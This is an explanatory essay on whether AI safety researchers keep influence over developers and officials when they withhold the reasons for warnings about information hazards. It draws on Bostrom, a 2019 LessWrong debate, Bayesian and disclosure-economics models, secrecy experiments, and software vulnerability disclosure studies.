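# Whether secrecy can give AI safety researchers lasting influence over people who must act on their warnings

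## How AI safety researchers came to argue about secrecy

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of their work consists of warning people who could reduce the danger, such as the companies that train AI models or the officials who regulate them. To check a warning, these people need the evidence and argument behind it, which are sometimes dangerous to share. Suppose a researcher works out why a certain way of training a model leads it to deceive its users, and the explanation also shows how to build a more powerful model. Publishing the explanation might persuade one developer to stop using the method but teach ten others to use it. If the researcher withholds it, the developer has to take the warning on trust.

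Tan (2026), in *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, a note on the discussion forum LessWrong, guessed that AI companies have alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) that they can never publish because it is too close to their trade secrets about training. A company in that position has both commercial and safety motives for secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell which one explains its silence.

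### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He set aside false information, though it can also do damage.

Three of the many types of hazard in Bostrom's catalogue bear directly on warnings. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which a researcher can often leave out of a warning and still make the argument. An idea hazard is harder to handle because the general idea is enough to enable harm. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to build a bomb. A well-prepared developer can work out the details from that idea, and merely demonstrating that such a bomb is possible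 makes others more likely to succeed. In such cases, explaining the reasons for a warning may reveal the dangerous knowledge. An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search through a huge number of possible methods, and defenders who visibly concentrate on one weakness shorten that search.

Bostrom added that clumsy concealment can make things worse, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. When Margaret Thatcher tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, it became a bestseller. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to stay safe by issuing an unexplained warning, meaning one whose author keeps the reasons from the people who are supposed to act on it. An adversary who hears the warning learns that there is something to find,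 while those people still have nothing to check.

Bostrom did not argue for secrecy. He did not estimate how common these hazards are or weigh them against the benefits of openness, and he suggested milder remedies, such as putting less effort into discovering certain things. He also quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, an advocate of openness in military research, who held that people inside secretive institutions defend secrecy partly because their power comes from access to secrets. Bostrom agreed that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. Eight years later, a much blunter version of that scepticism appeared on LessWrong.

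### Artefacts, reasons and chosen recipients

People in this debate use "secrecy" for different practices, including withholding an artefact and withholding the reasons for a warning. OpenAI did the first when it announced its text-generating model GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It withheld the full trained model for fear of misuse but published a technical paper, so readers could assess the company's worry without access to the model. When the reasons for a warning are withheld, listeners can't assess it this way and have to rely on what they know of the source.

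Confidential disclosure means giving the full reasons for a warning only to chosen recipients. They can check the argument as thoroughly as they could check a published paper, but nobody else can check it. Computer security has long relied on this practice. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a person who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes later, usually after a fix or a deadline, often of 90 days. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes a variant from the Linux operating system. After realising that the fix for a recent flaw was insufficient, Hyunwoo Kim explained the danger to a closed list of Linux security engineers and published the corrected code without drawing attention to its purpose.

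An objection to one of these practices may not apply to the others. For example, if developers ignore claims they cannot check, that is a strong objection to unexplained warnings, but it hardly applies to a researcher who meets with those developers and shows them everything.

### The exchange of December 2019

The debate that set out the main positions began with a complaint about the Chatham House Rule, under which people at a meeting may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant wrote in *On the Chatham House Rule* that many attendees did not know the rule covered the list of participants. Garrabrant had broken that part many times, once by forwarding a logistics email home with the other guests' addresses visible.

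Ben Pace, one of the people who run LessWrong, reviewed the post in December 2019 and concluded more broadly that secrecy norms everyone thinks are simple are demanding and break easily. Pace had taken to opening conversations with 5 to 25 minutes on what each side could repeat, and regularly declined to hear secrets. The review describes a researcher who met a friend of Pace's to discuss secrecy. The friend gave detailed reasons for thinking that secrecy damaged their ability to coordinate. Ten minutes in, the researcher realised that explaining the disagreement would give the secret away. Pace still thought that few people were wrong to keep the secrets they kept, but worried that those who went quiet did not do the work of keeping public discussion alive.

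A commenter called jbash, who had spent much of a career around people trying to keep secrets, thought this did not go far enough. jbash wrote that secrecy "destroys your influence over people who might otherwise take warnings from you". It would also radically slow the researchers' own work, jbash argued, while organisations with more resources and more skill at espionage, especially governments, would learn nearly everything anyway. In the worst case, someone the researchers might have talked out of it would destroy the world.

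Pace replied that there are degrees of secrecy. Friends can usually keep gossip to themselves, and companies such as Apple and Facebook hide what they are working on. Pace was fairly sure that secrecy had been key to Apple's control of its brand and had not merely slowed the company down, and thought it plausible that others could reach a similar level. Keeping secrets from a foreign government is much harder. Pace largely conceded that a major government can get what it wants, except perhaps against a massive defensive effort. But Pace doubted that governments would necessarily end up in control, since with technologies as disruptive as AI or nanotechnology, some other group might do so instead.

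In reply, jbash argued that Apple is not a useful model. It is a single organisation with a clear boundary, and it is small enough that one can find the employee responsible for any given issue, so the people who need a piece of information seldom miss it. It also has well-defined procedures that it can enforce, and its secrets have to last perhaps two or three years. Thieves can do little with what they take. A Google employee who stole something from Apple could not publicise it inside Google, and would risk being fired or reported to the police for telling the wrong colleague. An idea that could cause a global catastrophe would attract far more determined thieves than the colour of the next iPhone, and fear of what a group of safety researchers might do would be unlikely to deter them.

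Pace also argued that secrecy can help even if governments see through it. Many excellent researchers do not work for any government, and Pace thought overall progress on a potentially dangerous technology would slow considerably if they could not get hold of an idea. Pace made this point about OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, and also raised the case of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI had announced in its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that it would keep results internal unless it decided to release them.

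Neither example persuaded jbash. OpenAI had published its methods and held back only the trained network, so it had concealed no ideas and could not have slowed anyone's research. MIRI was concealing ideas, which jbash expected to be "very counterproductive" for MIRI and its friends. jbash was content for researchers to think before they publish, but objected to treating secrecy as a default with no drawbacks and to believing that a group can keep secrets without strict formal controls, simply by deciding to "not release things".

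### Four claims that evidence could test

jbash argued from experience and Pace from examples, and neither offered data. But jbash's comments contain four claims that evidence could support or undermine, and some could be true even if others are false.

jbash's boldest claim is that nobody will change course "without a clear and detailed explanation of the reasons". Taken literally, the claim would be disproved by a single developer who delayed a product because of an unexplained warning. It is more useful to test how much less people do when the same source gives the same warning without the reasons. jbash had some grounds for expecting a large difference. Safety researchers will typically be arguing against a project that everybody else supports, perhaps after heavy investment, so the listener has a lot to lose by acting and a strong incentive to find the warning unconvincing.

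Confidential disclosure requires a warner to know whom to tell, and jbash denied that this is possible. The person about to make the mistake may be a stranger or a member of the warner's own community, and if that person is secretive too, nobody can see that they are working on the problem. But the Linux engineers already had a list of people to tell, and Apple's organisation chart is in effect such a list. For AI, whether a warner can draw up a list probably depends on the danger. Only a small number of companies can train the largest models, and a warner can name them, but anybody could have a method that works on small models with little computing power.

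Another argument, from jbash, was that secrecy slows allies more than adversaries. jbash expected anything interesting to leak eventually, and so saw secrecy as a way of controlling how fast information spreads. Among MIRI's allies, ideas would travel by rumour, and everyone would worry about what they were allowed to repeat. But if one of those ideas reached a large institution building dangerous systems, it might appear in the internal newsletter, and the institution would be good at hiding whatever it built from the idea. jbash thought secrecy would make the safety community lose its one advantage, which is that it takes up new ideas and changes course quickly.

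Pace's point about researchers outside government doesn't fully answer this claim, which is about relative speed. If, for example, a secret delayed dangerous work by six months and protective work by a year, it would leave the world worse prepared. But jbash was picturing adversaries who steal. If the danger comes from thousands of ordinary researchers who would build on a published idea without meaning any harm, secrecy could hold them back for a long time, because most of them will never steal anything. Much of the disagreement depends on which of these groups people fear.

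Pace's review mentions *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, a post describing a historical parallel that supports part of jbash's case. According to the post, President Truman and other top decision makers outside the Atomic Energy Commission did not know the size of the American nuclear stockpile as it grew. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, did not share what its intelligence could do, so it could confidently dismiss analysts at the RAND Corporation who found problems with its plans. The post recommends defining the bounds of secrecy well and arguing ideas out within them, rather than full openness. This is good evidence that secrecy can damage the judgement of the people keeping the secret. But the post contains no estimate of what the Soviet Union would have gained from a freer flow of information, so it does not settle whether secrecy hurts allies more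 than adversaries.

The last claim is that hints give the secret away. Software makers sometimes publish a cryptic instruction to block a certain kind of traffic until users have installed a patch. In jbash's experience, this can work for a couple of weeks but almost always backfires after that, because naming the subject is enough to start people looking, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

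By 2026 a couple of weeks looked generous, at least for software. Somebody noticed Kim's quiet change to the Linux code, worked out what it implied and published it, ending the agreed silence. Kuan-Ting Chen had independently reported the same flaw nine hours after Kim did. Chen's report is better evidence of how briefly any secret lasts when many groups are searching with AI tools than of how much hints reveal. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* also includes a quick trial with three AI models. All three immediately identified a security repair when given the full record of the fix. When they were given only the altered code, one rated a security repair as certain, one as probable and one as improbable. This is weak evidence, since each model was run only once and there was no control group. Software is also a favourable example for jbash, because an attacker can often test a guess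 about a software flaw quickly and with few resources, while checking a guess about a dangerous way of training AI could take months and a great deal of computing power.

### What would count as lasting influence

jbash also predicted a slower kind of loss. MIRI would have more trouble finding donors and collaborators as time went on, because people forget an organisation that does not talk and are reluctant to pay for work they cannot inspect. A test of jbash's view therefore has to follow a source over years and through more than one warning.

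A researcher has lasting influence if people still act on new warnings after receiving and judging several earlier ones. Acting means changing a decision, for example by delaying a release, redesigning a system or passing a rule. A meeting or a courteous reply does not count, and one emergency response is not enough. People may act on a first warning because of a reputation the researcher earned elsewhere, for instance through published work. By the fourth or fifth, they can also consider how the earlier warnings turned out, but this is hard to judge if the researcher gave no reasons. A developer who heeds an unexplained warning and then sees nothing go wrong cannot tell whether they averted a disaster or responded to a false alarm.

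## How people judge a warning whose reasons are withheld

jbash's boldest claim was that nobody changes course without a detailed explanation of the reasons. Probability theory offers a way to check whether a sensible listener would behave like that. The listener starts with some degree of belief that the danger is real, called a prior, and revises it when a warning arrives. How far to revise it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not.

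### How far an unexplained warning should move a listener

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new training method will produce a model that deceives its users. A safety researcher tells the developer to stop using the method but won't say why. The developer knows the researcher fairly well and thinks there is a 90% chance the researcher would warn about a dangerous method. But the researcher worries a lot, so the developer thinks there is also a 30% chance of a warning about a harmless one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3.

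A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, the developer multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of 3 and gets 3 to 19, or about 14%. The warning nearly triples the developer's estimate of the chance of danger, but if the developer delays a product only when that chance is above 25%, the product still ships on time.

Now suppose the researcher explains everything, and the developer's engineers look for a hole in the argument and find none. The researcher might produce an argument that survives this check with probability 0.8 if the danger is real but only 0.02 if it is not, because it is hard to build a convincing case for a danger that does not exist. The likelihood ratio is then 40, the odds become 40 to 19, and the developer's belief rises to about 68%, so the developer delays.

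So far this supports jbash, but "Nobody will act" is too strong. Suppose a more careful researcher also catches 90% of real dangers but warns about only 3% of harmless methods. An unexplained warning from this person has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the developer's estimate of the danger from 5% to about 61%. The economist Paul Milgrom made the general point in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). For any prior belief, two pieces of evidence with the same likelihood ratios should leave a listener with the same final belief, whatever form the evidence takes. An unexplained "stop" from someone who is almost never wrong can therefore be as informative as a long technical paper, while one from someone who says it about every method is uninformative, because that person would say it whether or not the danger was real.

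The 25% threshold depends on the loss from acting. As a rough rule, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the harm, multiplied by its size, exceeds the loss from the precaution. A 25% threshold fits a delay whose losses are a quarter as large as the harm it would prevent. If they were only a tenth as large, the worrier's 14% would be enough. With a 25% threshold and a 5% prior, the developer needs a likelihood ratio above about 6.3 to act, so a researcher who catches 90% of real dangers must raise the alarm about at most 14% of harmless methods for the warnings to meet the threshold.

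Where the listener starts matters just as much:

| What the listener receives | Likelihood ratio | Belief from a 1% prior | Belief from a 5% prior | Belief from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained warning from the worrier | 3 | 3% | 14% | 43% |
| Unexplained warning from the careful researcher | 30 | 23% | 61% | 88% |
| Reasons that survive checking | 40 | 29% | 68% | 91% |

A listener with a prior of 20% will act on any of these, but one with a prior of 1% will act only on the reasons, which barely meet the threshold. The claim comes closest to being true for the projects jbash had in mind, which everybody supports and has paid for, because priors there are probably low and thresholds high.

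Giving reasons also helps a developer judge whether warnings are independent. If two worriers warn the developer independently, their likelihood ratios multiply to 9, which raises a 5% prior to 32%, past the threshold. But if both heard the same argument from the same friend, the second warning adds almost nothing. A developer who can't see the reasons can't tell these cases apart, and should be wary of relying on the number of warnings from a small community whose members all talk to each other.

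Reasons can make a warning easier to act on as well as more believable. An unexplained warning about a training method leaves the developer to choose between abandoning the whole method and ignoring the warning. With an explanation, the engineers might find that the danger lies in one step, which they can replace in an afternoon. They would need less confidence in the warning to make that change than to abandon the method.

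### Why silence looks like bad news

The calculation took the false-alarm rates as given, but a listener can also learn from a source's choice not to explain. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly in the case of sellers who know more about their products than buyers do.

Milgrom analysed what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has data about a product and can report or conceal any of it but cannot lie, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers at first value any product without a published test result at the average, 50. Every seller whose product scores above 50 then has a reason to publish. Buyers infer that the unpublished products all score below 50 and value them at 25. Sellers whose products score between 25 and 50 then publish too, and buyers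 value the remaining products at 12.5. This continues until only the worst product has no published result.

Milgrom called the buyer's eventual attitude "extreme skepticism". The buyer assumes that a seller hides information only when it is very unfavourable, so the seller's best reply is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman reached much the same conclusion in a paper published the same year. A researcher who urges a developer to stop is like the seller, and the strength of the researcher's argument is like the quality of the product. If explaining had no drawbacks, a developer could fairly conclude that a researcher who won't explain has a weak argument.

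The result holds only if disclosure is free, the buyer can detect that the seller is holding something back, and the buyer knows that the seller has something to disclose. These are strong assumptions, and when later economists relaxed them, they found that silence was much weaker evidence that the seller was hiding something bad.

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model of companies and investors assumes that disclosure has a cost, for example because competitors could use the information. Zhu explains in lecture slides on the model that traders who hear nothing cannot be sure whether the news is bad, or good but not good enough to justify the cost. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose publishing a result costs the seller 10. A seller with a score of 20 would net 10 by publishing. Buyers who know that everyone below 20 stays silent will also value silence at 10, so this seller does equally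 well either way, and everyone with a higher score publishes. If the cost rises to 30, all sellers below 60 stay silent and buyers value silence at 30. Once the cost reaches 50, nobody publishes, and buyers learn nothing from silence.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence also hurts a seller less if the seller may have nothing to disclose, because buyers can't tell sellers with bad results from sellers who never ran a test. If buyers know that one seller in ten has no result, the value they assign to silence in the same example rises from 0 to about 24. If half of the sellers have none, it rises to about 41. A researcher may likewise have no argument to hide, only an uneasy feeling based on years of watching models fail. A developer can reasonably give that feeling less weight than a proof, but has no reason to treat it as a flawed proof.

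If everyone can see that the reasons for an AI warning would be dangerous to publish, a developer should be only slightly more suspicious of a researcher who withholds them. Total silence should raise more suspicion when the danger lies in specific details, which Bostrom calls a data hazard, than when it lies in the general idea, which he calls an idea hazard, because the researcher could have left out the details and shared the rest.

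Verrecchia's investors know what disclosure costs, but a developer who hears "I cannot tell you, it is hazardous" has to take the researcher's word for both the danger and the harm disclosure would do. An honest researcher with a frightening result can say this, but so can someone who wants attention or wants to slow down a rival, and so can a sincere researcher whose argument contains a mistake that nobody has found because nobody has seen the argument. They can all say it equally easily, so if it worked well, more people with weak arguments would use it. If that raised the rate of unexplained false alarms from 0.3 to 0.6, the likelihood ratio in the worked example would fall from 3 to 1.5, and even an honest researcher's warning would raise the developer's belief to only about 7%.

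In another respect, the economic model may be too harsh on honest researchers. Zhu notes that the model treats the cost of disclosure as independent of the news itself. With AI, the most alarming arguments may be the most dangerous to share. If so, silence from a trustworthy source would suggest that the danger is serious and the withheld argument is strong. This only helps a source the listener already believes is honest.

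Real people are less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had pairs of people play a game in which a sender with private information chose whether to show it to a receiver. Senders showed favourable information and hid unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen, unless they got repeated feedback on how the rounds turned out. This is evidence against jbash's view that listeners dismiss anything they can't check. It also suggests that some of people's trust in those who withhold information comes from inexperience and may not last.

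### When it is reasonable to rely on someone else's reasons

People learn much of what they know from others without ever examining the evidence. There are two well-known arguments, one mathematical and one philosophical, that this can be entirely rational.

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a surprising result, known as Aumann's agreement theorem, about two people who start with the same prior, receive different private evidence and update correctly. If their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on, then the numbers must be equal, even if the two people never exchange any evidence. If a researcher announces 70% and a developer announces 20%, each must treat the other's number as a summary of evidence they have not seen, and neither can simply accept the disagreement. John Geanakoplos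 and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if two such people keep announcing their revised numbers, they will agree after a finite number of rounds, at least when the number of possible pieces of evidence is finite.

A researcher who announces only a probability may reach agreement with a developer without either learning what the other knows. Suppose Ann sees one tossed coin, Bob sees another, and they want to know whether the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree, and repeating their estimates would tell them nothing new. If they told each other what they had seen, they would have the answer at once. Similarly, a researcher may know that a technique becomes dangerous when combined with a certain design, while the developer knows that the company secretly uses that design. Exchanging overall probabilities is not guaranteed to bring those two facts together.

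Aumann's theorem also requires honest announcements. A researcher who badly wants a delay may say 70% while believing 20%, and a developer who suspects this will discount the number. The theorem's assumption of a shared prior is an even bigger problem. If a researcher who honestly says 70% started at 5%, like the developer, the hidden evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 44, and the developer should also move to 70%. If the researcher started at 50%, the ratio is only 2.3, and the developer should move from 5% to about 11%. An honest 70% should therefore stop a project only if the researcher started out about as unworried as the developer. Developers tend to suspect, often correctly, that people who go into AI safety were worried to begin with.

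The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think somebody else does. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment or personally vouched for every part of it. If relying on others' evidence were irrational, hardly anyone could rationally believe the result, not even the people who produced it. Hardwig concluded that a layperson who insists on judging a specialist question unaided will often end up with worse beliefs than one who defers to specialists.

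Hardwig's listener needs grounds for thinking the expert competent and honest, but does not need to share the expert's prior. In a later paper, Hardwig stressed how much science depends on the character of scientists. In ordinary science, though, part of the listener's confidence comes from other specialists. A patient who can't follow a paper on heart drugs can still count on cardiologists to have read it and complained if it was wrong. When a researcher tells no one the reasons for a warning, the listener has to defer to an expert whom no other expert has been able to correct. Sharing the reasons confidentially with even a few capable people would restore some of that protection.

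The argument for deference is also much stronger for some listeners than for others. A minister who could not follow the technical reasons anyway loses little by not seeing them, as long as someone competent has. A developer of large AI models has technical expertise and may know more about the system in question than the person issuing the warning, so it is hard to argue that the developer should defer rather than check.

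### The argument over AI timelines

In 2019, LessWrong users argued about withheld reasons in the comments on a post called *The AI Timelines Scam*. Timelines here are forecasts of when AI will match human abilities. The post criticized people who claim that others will soon build such an AI, that their own side must therefore build it first, and that everyone should discuss strategy in private so the others don't get the wrong ideas. According to the post, such claims generally rested on frightening stories and had little evidence behind them.

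A MIRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, defended some of this secrecy. If someone thinks timelines are short because technologies X and Y might fit together neatly, the employee argued, announcing it would make short timelines more likely, since somebody would try it. The employee compared this to scientists who had private information about whether nuclear weapons were possible and good reason to keep quiet. The employee admitted that a researcher who told nobody might never learn that others had already tried combining X and Y and failed. The employee thought private discussion would catch more of these errors than no discussion, but doubted that public discussion would do much better.

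As a compromise, another commenter proposed that forecasters publish their full probability distribution and state what percentage of their reasoning rested on technical views they would not share. They would publish the rest of their reasoning, such as arguments from how often similar predictions had come true. The commenter saw little harm in saying which types of reasoning one finds persuasive, and serious harm in having no good public discussion. Without such discussion, safety researchers would be wrong more often and would waste effort rederiving each other's arguments and working out whom to trust. The field would also look less credible to outsiders, including other AI researchers. The commenter added that the more likely a private forecast is to be wrong, the less harm sharing it does. The MIRI employee mostly agreed, especially with this last point.

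The proposal would help with the problem of different priors, though a percentage is an awkward way to express it. A forecaster could more usefully say, "I am at 70%, and the public evidence alone would put me at 20%." A listener could check the 20% and work out that the forecaster gives the private evidence a likelihood ratio of about 9. A listener who accepted the 20% but trusted the forecaster only enough to give the private evidence a ratio of 3 would arrive at about 43%. The forecaster could still exaggerate the private evidence, but only by openly stating a number that people could later compare with events.

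According to the MIRI employee, even explaining the reasons for secrecy can mislead people. Someone might have five reasons for wanting privacy but be free to state only three, and stating those three would make the explanation falsely seem complete. The employee gave the everyday example of a student who hides some opinions because they hope to advise governments. Saying publicly "I want to hide my views on X" could damage the student's prospects much as revealing the views would.

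A critic in the same discussion accepted secrecy about technical details but not about strategy. The critic argued that stupid decisions come from bad beliefs about strategy, so people who want the public to stay ignorant of it should expect the public to suspect their motives. A defender of secrecy, who had no connection to MIRI or any other safety institution, replied with an imaginary researcher, Alice, who has found a topic that is dangerous to discuss and can't explain why without discussing it. If everyone distrusts her for keeping quiet, she must either reveal something dangerous or suffer for being right. She might even avoid looking into such topics, which would be bad for safety research.

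The critic was impatient with Alice's secrecy. Alice could cite historical cases, describe a hypothetical one, or tell Carol, whom both she and the listener trust, and let Carol say how dangerous the information is. If Alice refused to do any of these, she might still be right, but her reputation would suffer because that was unlikely. The critic thought that when such a person was wrong, the secrecy usually had more to do with the dynamics of a clique than with plain selfishness.

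The critic has the stronger argument about what the listener should believe. It may be unfair to Alice that other people have used the same words for worse reasons, but that unfairness is not evidence that she is right. The defender's worry about incentives is still valid, because a community that penalises every silence will discourage people from learning things they might have to keep quiet about. An intermediary like Carol could resolve this problem, if any exist, and a later section discusses them.

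The MIRI employee also told a story about the Space Shuttle that suggests people sometimes act on hidden reasons. The American government justified the Shuttle as a way to save money, but the figures obviously did not support this. According to the employee, the Soviets trusted the Americans to be rational, inferred that the Shuttle must have a secret use, and built a copy to be ready when the secret came out. There was no such use. The employee's point was that strategy reveals details, because if there had been a secret use, the Soviets might have found it by asking what the Americans knew. But the Soviets also spent heavily on the strength of reasons they had never seen, because the Americans were paying for the Shuttle. An unexplained warning usually comes with no comparable expense.

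### Experiments on secrecy and belief

Psychologists and political scientists have tested how people respond to secrecy, almost always in foreign policy. Some of their results are evidence against jbash's claim. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) reported three experiments in which people took secrecy as a sign of quality. In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

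*Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an article in which the researchers describe their experiments. In the second, participants read two real American policy papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as previously classified. Most participants thought the paper with this label was more accurate and better reasoned. The third experiment used a real 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Participants who believed the memo had been secret found it more useful and accurate, and thought the government's decisions based on it were wiser.

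Secrecy raised people's ratings of information only modestly. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, gives average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11. In The New York Times, Van Boven and Judd described the effect as people inflating the value of information simply because it is secret. Some of Schneier's readers thought the participants were being sensible. One of them, Nicholas Bohm, pointed out that governments defend keeping minutes secret because officials speak more frankly in private, so it is reasonable to expect a once-secret document to be franker than one written for the public.

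The participants in the second and third experiments were judging labeled documents that they could read, much like a developer who has received a confidential disclosure. A developer who gets an unexplained warning sees the label but no argument. Another of Schneier's readers, who had read the full paper, said the researchers picked obscure topics because participants would already have opinions about familiar ones. A developer, by contrast, will usually have strong opinions about a project it has spent years on.

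*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) comes closer to testing a source that withholds information. In two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, messages from unnamed officials increased support for a government's covert action more than messages attributed to a source did. They did so by leading people to infer that the action was succeeding, and the effect did not depend on party loyalty. People seem to have treated an anonymous official as an insider who knew how the action was going. But these officials belonged to a government with intelligence agencies, and they were reassuring people about something already under way. A safety researcher usually brings unwelcome news and has no such institution to make the warning credible.

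In studies of secret decisions, as opposed to secret information, secrecy tends to lower people's opinion of what was decided. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* reports an experiment on 2,575 people from a representative German panel in July 2017. Everyone read about an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia, on either trade or the environment, with the same likely benefits and drawbacks. Some read that the public could follow every step of the negotiations online, and others that the results came out only at the end. Secrecy reduced the chance of a favourable rating by about 20 percentage points for both kinds of agreement. It lowered ratings even among people who thought they personally gained from globalisation. Since the terms did not change, participants were marking the agreement down for how governments had reached it.

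Americans asked about covert operations were more forgiving, at least once they knew the outcome. *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick, 2020) reports three experiments run in November 2018, each with 1,000 American adults. Participants read about a foreign crisis, such as a dictator torturing his people, and about American help for rebels that the government had either announced or kept completely secret. They rated the government's actions from 1 to 7, then again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

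Before participants knew the outcome, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points in the first two experiments and about 0.9 in the third, where military experts had agreed that secrecy would make no difference to the result. After participants learned the outcome, the penalty shrank to between 0.16 and 0.29 points in the first two experiments and 0.55 in the third. Success raised approval by about 1.2 points in every experiment. Across all the analyses, the effect of success was 2.5 to 6.5 times as large as the effect of secrecy. When Myrick repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people and gave them all the information at once, the effect of secrecy was even smaller.

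This is encouraging for secretive sources only if people can see their successes. People can see whether a covert operation removed a dictator, but a developer who heeds a warning usually sees nothing happen, so the penalties measured before people knew the outcome are the better guide to how they will judge the researcher. The larger penalty in the third experiment suggests that people dislike secrecy more when it serves no purpose, although Myrick tested this on a separate sample.

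In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick (2023) gave American adults different official justifications for negotiating in secret. Participants generally disliked secrecy, but found it more acceptable when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when a government was trying to avoid criticism at home. A researcher who cites an information hazard is giving the kind of justification that people tend to accept, but a company that wants to hide an embarrassing result can give the same one. A developer who receives a warning has to work out whether the stated justification is true, which the participants in this experiment did not have to do.

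These survey participants also lost nothing by calling a memo accurate or approving of a secret operation, so even a slight change of opinion could show up in their answers. A developer with a 25% threshold for delaying a release can raise its estimate substantially, from 5% to 14%, and still release the product on the planned date. In a survey, the same developer's answers would suggest that an unexplained warning had influenced it.

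## Whether private warnings get software makers to act

Unlike the people in those surveys, a software maker that acts on a warning has to take engineers off other work. Security researchers have privately warned software makers for decades, and economists have measured how the companies respond. The warnings usually include the full reasons, so the results show how well confidential disclosure works, but not how companies would treat an unexplained warning.

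### From private report to publication

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder is the person who discovers a flaw, and the vendor is whoever makes or maintains the software. Anthropic, an AI company that uses its models to look for flaws in other people's software, sets out the disclosure steps in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

Suppose Anthropic tells a vendor about a serious flaw on 1 March 2027. The report explains the flaw and includes a possible patch if Anthropic has one. If the vendor doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. The best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which works with vendors and publishes advisories that tell users how to protect themselves. The vendor has until 31 March to release a patch, and Anthropic may grant another 14 days if the vendor is making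 progress. If the patch comes out on 20 March, Anthropic will generally wait until 19 April to publish the full technical details, so that users have time to install it. If the vendor does nothing, Anthropic discloses the flaw publicly when the deadline passes. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is 7 days.

The disclosure deadline gives the vendor time to repair the software before most attackers hear about the flaw. It also gives the vendor a reason to hurry, which vendors would not need if they fixed flaws promptly once they understood them.

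### What publicity adds to an explanation

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang measured how much publicity affects software makers' release of patches. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected reports of flaws. The data cover 2001 to 2003, according to *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a Shape of Code blog post that re-analysed them.

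A hazard model estimates the probability that a vendor who has not yet released a patch will release one at a given moment. It can include flaws that still had no patch when the study ended. It can also include flaws that became public while the vendor was working on them, treating each as private before disclosure and public afterward. A simple average of the time to a patch would be misleading because it can't account for either group.

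Disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day while the flaw is private, there is a 26% chance that the patch is out after 30 days. If publicity raises the daily chance to 2.4%, the 30-day chance rises to 52%.

In an earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) reported that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, or 2.37 times as likely, which is close to the later estimate. They also reported that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Both figures would fit a vendor that took 50 days on average without disclosure and 21 days with it, if the daily chance of a patch stayed constant over time in each case.

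The vendors had the technical explanation whether or not the public did, so the study measures what publicity adds to an explanation, not what an explanation adds to a bare warning. Many vendors were slow to act until other people also had the detailed explanation that jbash thought necessary. A private report may help a vendor understand a danger without giving it a motive to fix the problem quickly.

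Publicity gives software makers a motive to act because customers and attackers both learn of the flaw. Companies also lost market value when flaws in their products became public, according to earlier work by Telang and Wattal cited in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Nandkumar, Arora and Telang, 2006).

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster and responded faster when CERT/CC had handled the report. They suggested that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and that vendors valued its analysis. If that is right, a respected intermediary can speed up a response even from people who can check the report themselves. But CERT/CC may have tended to take on flaws that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway.

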